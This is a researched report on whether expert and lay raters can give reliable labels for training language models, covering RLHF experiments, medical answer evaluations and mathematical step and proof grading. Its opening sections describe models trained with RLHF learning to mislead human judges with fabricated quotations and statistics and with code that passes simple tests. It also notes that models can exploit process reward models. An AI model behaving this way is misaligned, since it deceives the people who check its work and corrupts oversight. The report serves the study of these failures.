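For the second task, the model wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a collection of difficult programming exercises. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, had ten minutes to judge each program and could write and run their own tests. Their pay ranged from $9 for a fully confident correct verdict to $1 for a fully confident wrong one.

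Wen and colleagues started with 45 freelancers and 20 students as judges, and after a trial round dropped those who were careless, cheated or agreed blindly with the model. The remaining judges did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

The researchers ran the reading experiment twice, each time with a different reward model. The task-specific model imitated human verdicts on arguments about such passages. The general model learned from ordinary users' votes on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). No large enough set of human verdicts existed for the programs, so the researchers simulated one. In a pilot, the students had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests available.

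| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Error rate before and after RLHF | False positive rate before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simulated reward | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The judges approved more answers after RLHF, although the models were barely more accurate. With the task-specific reward, the judges were wrong more than half the time, like the non-expert in the toy model. To keep the comparison fair, Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

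The readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness doesn't explain the decline. The decline was also widespread, with nine of the ten students and over 70% of the readers making more errors after RLHF. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead of the imperfect rewards, the false positive rate rose much less, which suggests that flaws in the reward caused the larger increase.

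On the reading task, the model invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the answers and the judges' written reasons show that the inventions became more convincing. Before RLHF, the invented evidence often made no sense or didn't fit the model's answer. In one case after RLHF, the model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up quotations full of economic statistics, and the judge cited the statistics as a reason to agree. The trained model also argued for the same option throughout, whereas the earlier model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Where the trained model's reasoning failed, it made a subtle mistake about cause and effect that was easier to miss.

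On the programming task, incorrect programs from the trained model often passed all three to five tests a student wrote. One passed every student test but only 26.8% of the tests in APPS. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the student's first test, so the worse program looked better. The trained model's programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled control flow, and students who couldn't follow the logic relied on their tests. The programs also had fewer of the obvious mistakes that students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

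Misled judges often did not know they were guessing. Readers accepted more wrong arguments with 100% confidence after the model was trained with RLHF. When the students, who knew the problems were difficult, accepted wrong programs, they mostly reported 75% confidence. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier study of fact-checking with AI help, found that users' average confidence was above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 when their verdicts were wrong. This is a problem for any labeling scheme that asks raters to flag what they cannot verify, because a rater taken in by a fabricated statistic believes the answer has been verified.

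The experiment has several limits. The models had 7 billion parameters and are long superseded, so current models may mislead raters in different ways. Three minutes is very little time to judge a long passage, and better working conditions might have narrowed the gap. The simulated reward for code partly builds in the result, since a model trained to pass simple tests will tend to satisfy people who check with simple tests. The simulation was at least realistic, as its verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between students.

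The study also did not compare judges of different ability, so it does not show whether professional programmers would have done better than the students. The students were not laypeople, but they still accepted almost half of the wrong programs the model wrote after RLHF, so some training in a field does not guarantee that raters will catch wrong answers.

### A dispute about the setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code behind these results and reran one of the two reading experiments. They report in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) that the training withheld essential information from both models. The reward model received the question, the options and the argument but not the passage, and the language model received only the first few hundred tokens of the passage. Using GPT-4o, they estimate that the shortened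 text was insufficient to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases. In their reproduction, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time and produced an argument for it regardless.

A model without the passage can't learn to answer correctly, and a reward model without it can't identify correct answers, so training can only make the answers more persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues gave both the full passage, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model and prompts but withheld the passage again, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall.

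Wen told Chandna and colleagues that human judges in earlier work had not seen the full story either. They replied that those judges had other aids, and that the paper never mentions the restriction. They object to the claim that a standard training procedure produced the effect, but do not dispute that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They did not repeat the human judgments. They looked only briefly at the programming task and found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short.

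The criticism seems right about standard training, and the effect sizes in the table should not be taken as typical of what a developer would get. But the human measurements still hold. Screened judges who were paid to be accurate accepted more wrong answers after a model had been trained to get high ratings from a judge that could not check its answers. In the corrected experiment, the reward model had been trained on ordinary users' votes, yet it moved the language model toward correct answers once both models could read the passage. Non-expert labels are therefore most dangerous when the relevant evidence is in neither the prompt nor the rater's own knowledge, as is often the case on hard tasks.

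### Whether raters learn to be suspicious

Nobody appears to have repeated the human part of Wen and colleagues' experiment with a current model. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related question of whether people become harder to fool after seeing many wrong answers from the same source. Participants discussed two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts with an AI assistant. Students in a trial run had answered only 47% of the questions correctly. The researchers instructed the assistant to argue for the correct option always, half the time or never.

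Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation adjusted quickly. By the final question, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time and the one that was always right 38%. Trust started high and fell only when participants received evidence of mistakes.

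Unlike preference labeling, a conversation let the assistant respond to doubts, and Jones and colleagues found conversations much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer. A rater comparing two answers may also find an objection to one of them in the other. But raters on hard tasks usually get no feedback, because few reference answers exist. And assistants arguing for the correct option had an advantage only with participants who were already very confident in their own answer.

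## Physicians and laypeople judging medical answers

Medicine is a good test of what training adds to a rater's judgment, because patients and physicians read the same answers with different knowledge. On HealthTap, an online platform where doctors answer questions, one patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, a condition in which air collects under the skin. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. A doctor replied that it would not, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by placing a drain between the ribs. A physician reading the model's reply would recognize that surgery is the wrong treatment, while a layperson who reads only that reply would see a short, cautious answer to the question.

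Laypeople can judge some things better than physicians, such as whether an explanation makes sense to a patient and whether it is clear what to do next, because physicians can only guess at these. Several research teams have shown both groups the same answers but often asked each group about different qualities, so it is hard to tell whether differences in their ratings reflect ability or the questions they were asked.

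### Laypeople and inaccurate answers

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 150 questions and the doctors' replies from HealthTap, then had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four practicing physicians marked the accuracy of each GPT-3 answer as "yes", "maybe" or "no". Their combined ratings put 56% of the answers in a high-accuracy group and 44% in a low-accuracy group. An answer that one physician marked "yes" and three marked "maybe" went into the low group, so that group contains doubtful answers as well as wrong ones.

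The researchers then drew 30 answers from each group and 30 doctors' replies. In one experiment, 96 online participants each rated ten of these without knowing who had written them. They judged validity with a yes or no and rated everything else on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Participants' rating | Doctors' replies | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
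| Trustworthy | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

The participants accepted 87% of the answers that physicians had doubted. They rated the accurate GPT-3 answers slightly higher than the inaccurate ones on every measure, but for validity, trust and completeness, Shekar and colleagues report significant differences only between the accurate GPT-3 answers and the doctors' replies.

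These laypeople seem far more credulous than those in Denecke and Gabarron's survey, who accepted only 23% of wrong advice, but that survey covered everyday complaints and let respondents give a neutral answer. The HealthTap questions were often more obscure, such as one about how medical marijuana interacts with two blood pressure drugs and a pacemaker.

Another 98 participants tried to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and were roughly as confident when wrong as when right.

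The doctors' replies may have done so badly partly because of how they were written. Participants found them harder to understand than GPT-3's. One began by repeating most of the patient's question, and another, on taping fingers for football, had several typing errors and an unclosed bracket. GPT-3 may therefore have had an advantage over these real forum replies that it would not have had over edited ones. Length does not explain the result, because the doctors' replies averaged 47 words and GPT-3's averaged 40 to 44, and the difference was not significant.

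The physicians' verdicts also have a weakness, because the four who sorted GPT-3's answers apparently knew that an AI had written them. When three of them also rated the doctors' replies, they scored the AI answers significantly lower on accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians rated both kinds of answer without knowing the source and found no significant difference on any of these measures. The 44% may therefore be too high. The lay raters also did not make a layperson's mistake by rating GPT-3 about as highly as the HealthTap doctors, since the physicians who did not know the source did the same. The stronger evidence against the lay raters is the small gap between their ratings of accurate and inaccurate AI answers.

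Participants had to imagine being the patient, and most were between 18 and 49. GPT-3 is also very old, and its wrong answers may have been easier or harder to spot than a current model's, since the questions that current models still get wrong are different.

### Different rating questions for each group

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) mainly studied whether language models' medical explanations reflect how the models reach their answers. In one experiment, five licensed physicians and ten laypeople rated answers to the same 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions. Most of the physicians were residents (doctors still in specialist training), and the laypeople were about 25 years old on average. Three models from 2025 answered every post, and the raters didn't know which model had written which answer.

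Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the physicians clearly distinguished between the models and the laypeople hardly did. The detailed scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, show a more complicated pattern.

| Rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
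| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Laypeople: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

The laypeople gave the models nearly equal scores for trustworthiness. On actionability, or whether the advice contains clear steps, they ranked the models in the same order as the physicians did on accuracy, with a wider gap between best and worst (0.71 points, against 0.54 for the physicians' accuracy scores). The physicians scored the models almost the same on logical consistency.

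Laypeople and physicians rated different qualities. The instructions to laypeople defined trustworthiness as whether an answer "sounds reliable and believable", while the physicians judged whether it was medically accurate. Three fluent models can all sound reliable, so a layperson who rates them that way has not made a mistake. The ratings don't show whether laypeople can detect inaccuracy, because the researchers didn't ask them about accuracy.

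Across the 30 posts, lay trust in ChatGPT's answers correlated at 0.50 with the physicians' scores for logical consistency but only 0.03 with their scores for accuracy. An attentive reader can tell whether an argument is consistent but needs outside knowledge to tell whether its facts are true. Gemini's answers fit this explanation less well, because lay trust in them had similar correlations with consistency (0.45) and accuracy (0.47). Afolabi and colleagues computed 45 such correlations, each from only 30 answers, so a few of the notable ones are probably due to chance.

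Laypeople also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate (a correlation of −0.37) or more complete (−0.38). A lay rater choosing one overall winner must therefore trade clarity against completeness.

An older study found the reverse, with laypeople distinguishing between two models more sharply than physicians did. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) evaluated Med-PaLM 2, a Google medical model long since overtaken by newer ones. The 15 physicians worked in the United States, Britain and India, in fields from general practice to surgery. The six lay raters were all in India and had no medical background, though four held a graduate degree or had postgraduate experience. Both panels rated answers one at a time, for 140 consumer health questions. The physicians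 rated each answer on 12 criteria, while the laypeople rated only whether it addressed what the person wanted to know and how helpful it was.

The laypeople called 64.3% of Med-PaLM 2's answers extremely helpful, compared with 17.1% for the first Med-PaLM. The physicians' ratings of the two models differed most on incorrect medical knowledge, which they found no sign of in 93.3% of Med-PaLM 2's answers and 82.9% of the first Med-PaLM's. In the journal version, *Toward expert-level medical question answering with large language models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2025) add that none of the differences in the physicians' ratings on these 140 questions remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

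The lay panel was not necessarily more perceptive. Med-PaLM 2's answers were longer, with a median of 794 characters against 565.5, and "extremely helpful" is a demanding category that leaves room for a large difference. The physicians mostly checked for faults, and both models' answers had few. With the results of Afolabi and colleagues, these ratings suggest that the question raters are asked can determine which group appears better at telling answers apart.

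### Physicians comparing pairs of answers

Med-PaLM 2 became known for a different result, that physicians preferred its answers to those of other physicians. Laypeople took no part in that comparison. For 1,066 consumer health questions, a physician saw an answer from the model and one from a doctor, in random order and without labels, and chose between them on nine points. The doctors who wrote the answers had unlimited time and access to reference works, and knew that they were writing for laypeople. Singhal and colleagues report these shares of the comparisons:

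| Which answer… | Med-PaLM 2 | Doctor | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| better reflects medical consensus | 72.9% | 11.8% | 15.3% |
| shows better understanding of the question | 56.9% | 9.6% | 33.5% |
| shows better recall of knowledge | 80.1% | 8.8% | 11.2% |
| shows better reasoning | 73.0% | 8.4% | 18.6% |
| has more inaccurate or irrelevant content | 26.6% | 14.1% | 59.4% |
| omits more important information | 6.3% | 64.0% | 29.7% |
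| is more biased toward a demographic group | 1.3% | 4.3% | 94.3% |
| could cause more severe harm | 6.4% | 41.8% | 51.8% |
| is more likely to cause harm | 6.7% | 44.5% | 48.8% |

The model did better on every point except inaccurate or irrelevant content. But when physicians rated answers one at a time, on the smaller set of 140 questions, they rated the two sources almost the same. They judged that 91.7% of the model's answers and 92.1% of the doctors' agreed with medical consensus, and that 93.3% of the model's and 92.9% of the doctors' could do no harm.

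Developers use pairwise comparisons partly because they reveal small differences, but a preference label doesn't record how small the difference was. Excluding ties, Med-PaLM 2 won 86% of the comparisons on consensus, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of about 1.8. A reward model trained on these choices would score Med-PaLM 2's answers far higher on consensus, although physicians had found both sources about equally sound when they read the answers one at a time.

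The fuller answer may also have influenced how the physicians judged other qualities, much as irrelevance influenced Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers when they judged facts. On the 140 questions, Med-PaLM 2's median answer was more than twice as long as the doctors' median of 337.5 characters, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may have helped the model. But the physicians also noticed that the model included more material that didn't belong, so they weren't simply rewarding length.

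The journal version adds a small pilot study that compares physicians with different amounts of relevant training. It used 20 questions that specialist physicians at Stanford had sent to a consultation service while treating patients. For each question, a specialist in the relevant field, a general physician and Med-PaLM 2 with web search wrote answers. Another specialist in that field and 11 general physicians then ranked the three answers by usefulness.

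Specialists and general physicians both preferred the specialist's answer to the model's about 60% of the time. But specialists preferred the model's answer to the general physician's 65% of the time, while general physicians liked the two about equally. Singhal and colleagues conclude that highly specialized raters may become necessary as models approach the level of physicians.

This is a reasonable hypothesis, but 20 questions can't establish it. With one specialist per question, 65% is 13 of 20, and a fair coin flipped 20 times would come up heads at least 13 times about 13% of the time. The specialists also judged that three of the model's answers and one of the general physicians' answers contained an error serious enough to harm a patient. They may have found the model's answers more useful and slightly more dangerous, though a difference of two answers could easily be due to chance.

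### Choosing the better answer and finding its errors

If a preference depended on finding errors, raters who agreed on the better answer would also mostly agree on what was wrong with the other one. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) collected judgments of both preference and errors. They used 70 real questions about drug treatment that hospital staff, nearly all of them physicians, had sent to Hannover Medical School's drug information center in 2023. The center's team had answered each question, and a senior physician had approved each reply. The researchers put the same questions, in German, to ChatGPT 3.5, which was already an older model.

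Three doctors with very different amounts of experience then judged both answers to every question.

| Doctor | Preferred the human answer | Found a factual error in the chatbot's answer | Found a factual error in the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident, 1 year of experience | 69 of 70 | 32 (45.7%) | 4 (5.7%) |
| Resident, 4 years | 68 of 70 | 23 (32.9%) | 5 (7.1%) |
| Specialist in clinical pharmacology, 23 years | 70 of 70 | 39 (55.7%) | 12 (17.1%) |

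Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa that works for more than two raters, was 0.943 for the preferences and 0.486 for the errors. Errors can't explain all of the preferences. The first-year resident chose the human answer 69 times but found an error in only 32 chatbot answers, so at least 37 of those choices were made for some other reason. The same subtraction gives at least 45 such choices for the other resident and 31 for the specialist.

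Choosing the better answer may therefore require less expertise than finding errors. A doctor can see that one answer discusses the patient's actual drugs while the other is general, without checking every statement in either. Choosing a doctor with 22 more years of experience would have changed only one of the preference labels for these 70 pairs, but the choice would have mattered a great deal if the developer had wanted a list of false statements.

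The errors could be serious. The chatbot described tazobactam, which doctors give with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. A preference label on such a pair records only that the rater preferred the human answer, not that the chatbot mistook insulin for a painkiller. The human answers were also shorter, with a median of 77 words against the chatbot's 186, so a reward model trained on these labels might learn to favor short answers instead of correct ones.

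The error counts only partly reflected the doctors' expertise, although Krichevsky and colleagues say that they did reflect it. The specialist found the most errors, but the first-year resident found more in the chatbot's answers than the resident with four years of experience did. The study had no reference answer to establish which reported errors were real. Some of the reported errors in the human answers were omissions, such as failing to warn about a bleeding risk, so the doctors may also have applied different definitions of an error.

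The near-unanimous preference needs more caution. Although the answers had no labels, the doctors identified the chatbot's answer in 99% to 100% of cases, so they may partly have been choosing the human author. This is plausible given how much the source affected the physicians in Shekar and colleagues' study. The three doctors also co-authored the study. All of them had medical degrees, so the results show that a junior doctor's preferences can match a specialist's but don't show that a layperson's would.

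The gap in quality was also probably unusually wide. In the toy model, even a rater with a modest k can pick the right answer when C is large. If two good answers differed in one dosage, the junior doctor would have to find the error to know which was better, and preferences would lose their advantage over error-finding.

Other medical panels have judged similar models very differently. Krichevsky and colleagues discuss a Danish study of clinicians' drug questions, in which evaluators rated ChatGPT 3.5's answers as good as or better than physicians' answers in 39 of 49 cases. Those evaluators were neither independent nor blinded. Krichevsky and colleagues also discuss a study by Ayers and colleagues, in which three evaluators rated ChatGPT's replies to patients on a public forum above physicians' replies for quality and empathy. ChatGPT's replies were also longer, with a median of 211 words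 against 52. The evaluators did not check facts, so their ratings don't show how many of ChatGPT's statements were wrong. Krichevsky and colleagues suggest that the chatbot could handle laypeople's questions but not the complex ones that clinicians ask.

### When patients and physicians choose the same system

Patients and physicians can also agree when they answer the same question. Kremer, Knitza and colleagues (2026), in *A patient-derived benchmark for evaluating large language models in connective tissue diseases*, asked German patient organizations for the 20 most important questions about each of four diseases: lupus, systemic sclerosis, Sjögren disease and inflammatory muscle disease. They put the 80 questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.0 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google Search, using Google's AI-written overview as its answer. Five patients with each disease and five board-certified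 rheumatologists, specialists in such diseases, then ranked the four answers by overall impression without knowing which system wrote each one.

| | Patients | Rheumatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked Gemini first | 59% | 63% |
| Ranked Gemini last | 9% | 6% |
| Ranked Google Search first | 7% | 3% |
| Ranked Google Search last | 55% | 57% |

The two groups agreed closely, and different rating questions can't explain it. But the rheumatologists also scored each system's medical correctness from 1 (excellent) to 5 (inadequate), and the average for every system and disease fell between 1.23 and 1.98. With so few errors to find, medical knowledge had little chance to change the ranking. Both groups were probably responding to clarity, completeness and tone, which patients can judge for themselves.

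Google also ranked low partly because it gave no answer to eight of the 80 questions, and the researchers counted each of those as a last place. That accounts for about 10 percentage points of its last-place share in both groups.

The totals show that patients and rheumatologists agreed about the systems overall, but not whether they agreed about individual answers. Each group could rank Gemini first about 60% of the time while preferring it on different questions. Individual patients and rheumatologists were not very consistent with others in their own group. Averages over many questions may be enough for a company choosing between systems, but agreement between the two groups on each pair matters more for training a reward model, which learns from individual pairs.

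The patients were also unusual lay raters. Half had lived with their disease for more than four and a half years, and 85% scored high on a questionnaire about finding and using health information online. A crowdworker reading about systemic sclerosis for the first time might rank the answers differently.

Kremer and colleagues describe an earlier study by Forte and colleagues in which patients often preferred ChatGPT-4's answers to those of rheumatologists. The model's answers were accurate, so patients probably preferred them because they were better presented. In cases like this, replacing patients with physicians as raters could make the labels less useful, because patients are the intended readers.

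### When they appear to diverge

In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) report a case where experts and patients favored different answers. They selected 50 medical questions with expert answers from websites of the US National Institutes of Health and 50 from an online consultation service where physicians reply to patients. They had several models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer the questions directly and also rewrite the expert answers.

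No model surpassed the physicians on epistemic criteria, which concern whether the content is sound, but patients consistently preferred the rewritten versions for clarity and emotional tone. This resembles the pattern in the toy model, where one group gives more weight to correctness and the other to surface quality.

The evidence for such a divide between physicians and patients is weak, though. Barone and colleagues used real patients but describe their expert evaluation as a "simulated expert assessment", so the result can't show how practicing physicians would have voted. The two sides also judged different qualities, as in the experiment by Afolabi and colleagues. A physician could consider the original answer medically sound and still agree that the rewritten one was clearer.

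Patients may have preferred the rewritten answers because they were clearer, not because they overlooked errors. The physicians' answers required about 11.5 to 12.5 years of US schooling to read, and some of the unaided answers from GPT-5 and Claude required about 17. Rewriting made the text easier to read and kept its meaning close to the original, with similarity scores of up to 0.93, where 1 would mean the same meaning. If the medical content stays the same, a patient is right to choose the clearer version.

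Barone and colleagues acknowledge that their similarity measure doesn't capture details such as an incorrect dosage, so it is hard to know whether the medical content stayed the same. A rewritten answer that changed 5 milligrams to 50 could score as nearly identical to the original, and a patient judging it for clarity and tone would have no reason to mark it down.

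## Labeling steps and proofs in mathematics

A preference label on two medical answers does not show where the worse one went wrong. Developers can locate errors more easily in mathematics, because each claim in a written solution should follow from the ones before it. A step label is a rater's judgment of whether one of these claims is correct. Mathematics also has firmer reference answers than medicine, but most of them cover only the final result, which a model can get right through wrong reasoning.

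### Cutting a solution into steps

Ordinary mathematical writing does not mark where each step ends, so Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, first trained an OpenAI model to put each step on its own line. Human raters then labeled each step positive (correct and reasonable), negative (incorrect or unreasonable) or neutral (ambiguous, such as a step that was technically valid but misleading or unhelpful).

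One problem asked for the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 20. The model began by restating the task and suggesting prime factorization, and the rater marked both steps neutral. The third step gave 200,000 as 2⁹ × 5⁴. That product is 320,000, so the rater marked the step negative and stopped. The model had gone on for thirteen more steps and answered 320,000, which cannot divide 200,000 because it is larger. The rater spent less than five minutes on the solution.

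Researchers differ in how they label the steps after an error. Lightman and colleagues left them unlabeled. In *AutoPRM* (2024), raters looked for the first significant error, and every later step counted as incorrect. An error was significant if the reasoning was wrong or if nobody could reach the right solution without revising that step. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had raters judge every step but told them to reject any that relied on an earlier mistake. If a model writes that 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, both steps are wrong under this rule, even though 3 + 5 does equal 8. The share of steps labeled correct in a dataset therefore depends partly on its labeling rules.

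### How small error rates add up

A rater who rarely mislabels a step can still often mislabel at least one in a long solution. If each label is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, the chance that all the labels in a 20-step solution are right is 0.98²⁰, or 67%.

| Accuracy per step | All 10 labels right | All 20 right | All 50 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 98% | 82% | 67% | 36% |
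| 99.5% | 95% | 90% | 78% |

Stopping at the first error reduces the number of steps a rater must label correctly. If the first mistake is in step 5, a rater who labels each step with 98% accuracy gets all five labels needed to locate it right about 90% of the time.

Accuracy per step also doesn't distinguish between marking correct steps as wrong and missing real errors. Suppose a 20-step solution has exactly one wrong step. The two raters below both label about 98% of its steps correctly.

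| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a correct step | 98% | 99% |
| Catches a wrong step | 98% | 80% |
| Accepts all of a flawless 20-step solution | 67% | 82% |
| Accepts all of a 20-step solution with one wrong step | 1.4% | 17% |

The lenient rater accepts the flawed solution about twelve times as often, so a developer who buys step labels also needs to know the false positive rate.

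### Training a model on step labels

A process reward model learns from step labels. After each step, it predicts the probability that the step is correct, and training raises the probability it gives to the rater's label. Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying these probabilities. Twenty steps at 0.98 give a score of 0.67, while a single step at 0.1 keeps the score at or below 0.1. An outcome reward model instead gives the whole solution one score and usually learns from an automatic check of the final answer.

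In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on each reasoning step with feedback on only the final answer, using grade-school problems. Both led to similar final-answer accuracy, and final-answer feedback needed fewer labels. But step feedback, or something that approximated it, helped reduce errors in the reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder problems and far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. For each of 500 test problems, a model generated up to 1,860 solutions and each reward model picked one. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of problems, and the outcome reward model did so for 72.4%. The most common answer was right for 69.6%.

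Those two reward models learned from different solutions, so the difference in their results may not come only from the type of label. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained both kinds of model on identical solutions, and the one trained on step labels still did better. But they could not afford enough human labels for this experiment, so they used their large reward model as the rater. The experiment therefore supports labeling steps, but not necessarily using human raters to do it.

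OpenAI screened the PRM800K raters by giving them all the same 30 questions. It later mixed in solutions with known labels to check their work. Raters could flag a step they did not know how to label, but rarely did.

The researchers also deliberately chose difficult material, mostly showing raters solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model, because labels on such solutions correct the reward model's mistakes. In simulations, this selection made labeling about 2.6 times as efficient. It probably also made raters' mistakes more likely, since the solutions had already misled a reward model trained on earlier labels. Because the automatic check sometimes misgraded a final answer, a rater may occasionally have searched for an error that did not exist. An error rate of even 2% would mean 16,000 wrong labels in PRM800K.

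### Labels from sampled continuations

Human step labels are good but expensive, according to *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), and many developers therefore label steps automatically. Usually, a model is given a solution up to a certain step and finishes it several times. If enough continuations reach the known final answer, the step is labeled correct.

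As Pandit and colleagues point out, this method measures whether a step could lead to the right answer, not whether the step is true. A model continuing from the false claim about 200,000 might factor the number again, this time correctly, and reach the right answer of 40,000. The false step would then receive a positive label.

Suppose, for illustration, that a step counts as correct if at least one of eight continuations succeeds. If the model recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, that step gets a positive label 57% of the time. Correct steps can also be labeled wrong, especially on hard problems. If the model succeeds from a correct step on an easy problem 30% of the time, all eight continuations fail 6% of the time. If it succeeds 5% of the time on a hard problem, all eight fail 66% of the time. A stricter rule would reject more wrong steps but also more correct ones.

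*R-PRM* (2025) likewise describes sampled labels as biased, noisy and requiring a lot of computation. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models* combines such labels with a language model's judgment of each step. The larger of the resulting reward models scored well (78.3) on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in solutions to problems from grade school to Olympiad level. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions. The same model scored 37.3 on this task with the harder proofs in Hard2Verify.

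Most problems in ProcessBench have a short final answer, while 78.5% of the answers in Hard2Verify are to open-ended questions. Developers most need automatic labels of this kind for proofs, but the labels are least available there because it is hard to score a continuation as a success or a failure without a short final answer to check.

Training directly on such scores is also riskier. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a language model can learn to exploit a process reward model's errors and earn high scores without reasoning any better. Models learn to exploit raters' reliance on fluency in the same way.

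### Right answers and invalid proofs

Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) found in *Proof or Bluff?* that models often checked small cases and then asserted without proof that the pattern always held. A student who works this way may get full marks on a multiple-choice exam but none on a proof.

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between final-answer accuracy and proof accuracy on 112 competition problems with short answers. People judged the reasoning in solutions whose final answer was right. When a solution also needed a valid proof to count, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. The two models had similar final-answer accuracy, so checking only final answers would have hidden most of the difference between them. Newer models may have smaller gaps.

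The models' solutions also rarely included a warning that a proof was incomplete. Only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions contained a statement that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 produced all but five of those. The tone of the rest would have given a rater little sign that they were wrong.

### Who grades proofs

For *Proof or Bluff?*, four judges graded language models' solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each judge had been on their country's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) team or reached the final stage of selection for it. Eleven models attempted each problem four times, and two judges scored each solution from 0 to 7. The competition publishes no official marking scheme, so the judges first wrote one.

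The Open Proof Corpus used 13 judges with similar backgrounds. In four weeks they labeled 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect, an average of almost 390 each. They could decline proofs they found too convoluted or outside their expertise. Partway through, Dekoninck and colleagues began showing them a list of possible issues in each proof, written by OpenAI's o4-mini, without an overall verdict. The judges said this made them faster and more accurate.

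Hard2Verify took much longer for far fewer answers. Its 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, spent over 500 hours on 200 answers. Each answer took an average of 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review, or about 16 minutes per step. The rater who found the false factorization of 200,000 needed less than five minutes for a whole solution, but finding that error took only multiplication. The Hard2Verify annotators had to check that every theorem's conditions held, and when a model wrote that a second case followed "by a similar argument", they had to work out whether it did.

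Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, released IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 model-written proofs graded by human experts. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, inserted subtle errors into correct proofs to produce 48 flawed ones, which two experts graded. Inserting errors lets researchers control them, but models may make different errors on their own.

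None of these projects compared specialists with lay raters. Ospanov and colleagues planned a check by non-experts but left it out because the proofs were too specialized. The results therefore show how reliable specialists are, but not how much better they are than lay raters, who would probably do poorly on Olympiad proofs.

The nearest comparison of expert and non-expert raters comes from university courses. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), graduate and undergraduate teaching assistants gave the same grade for solution quality 87% of the time. Undergraduate assistants have several years less training than graduate assistants, but they aren't laypeople. On course-level proofs, a rater who has recently learned the material may be almost as useful as a more advanced one.

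### How far graders agree

About 10% of the proofs in the Open Proof Corpus received two independent verdicts, which matched 90.4% of the time. If p is a judge's error rate and errors are independent, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

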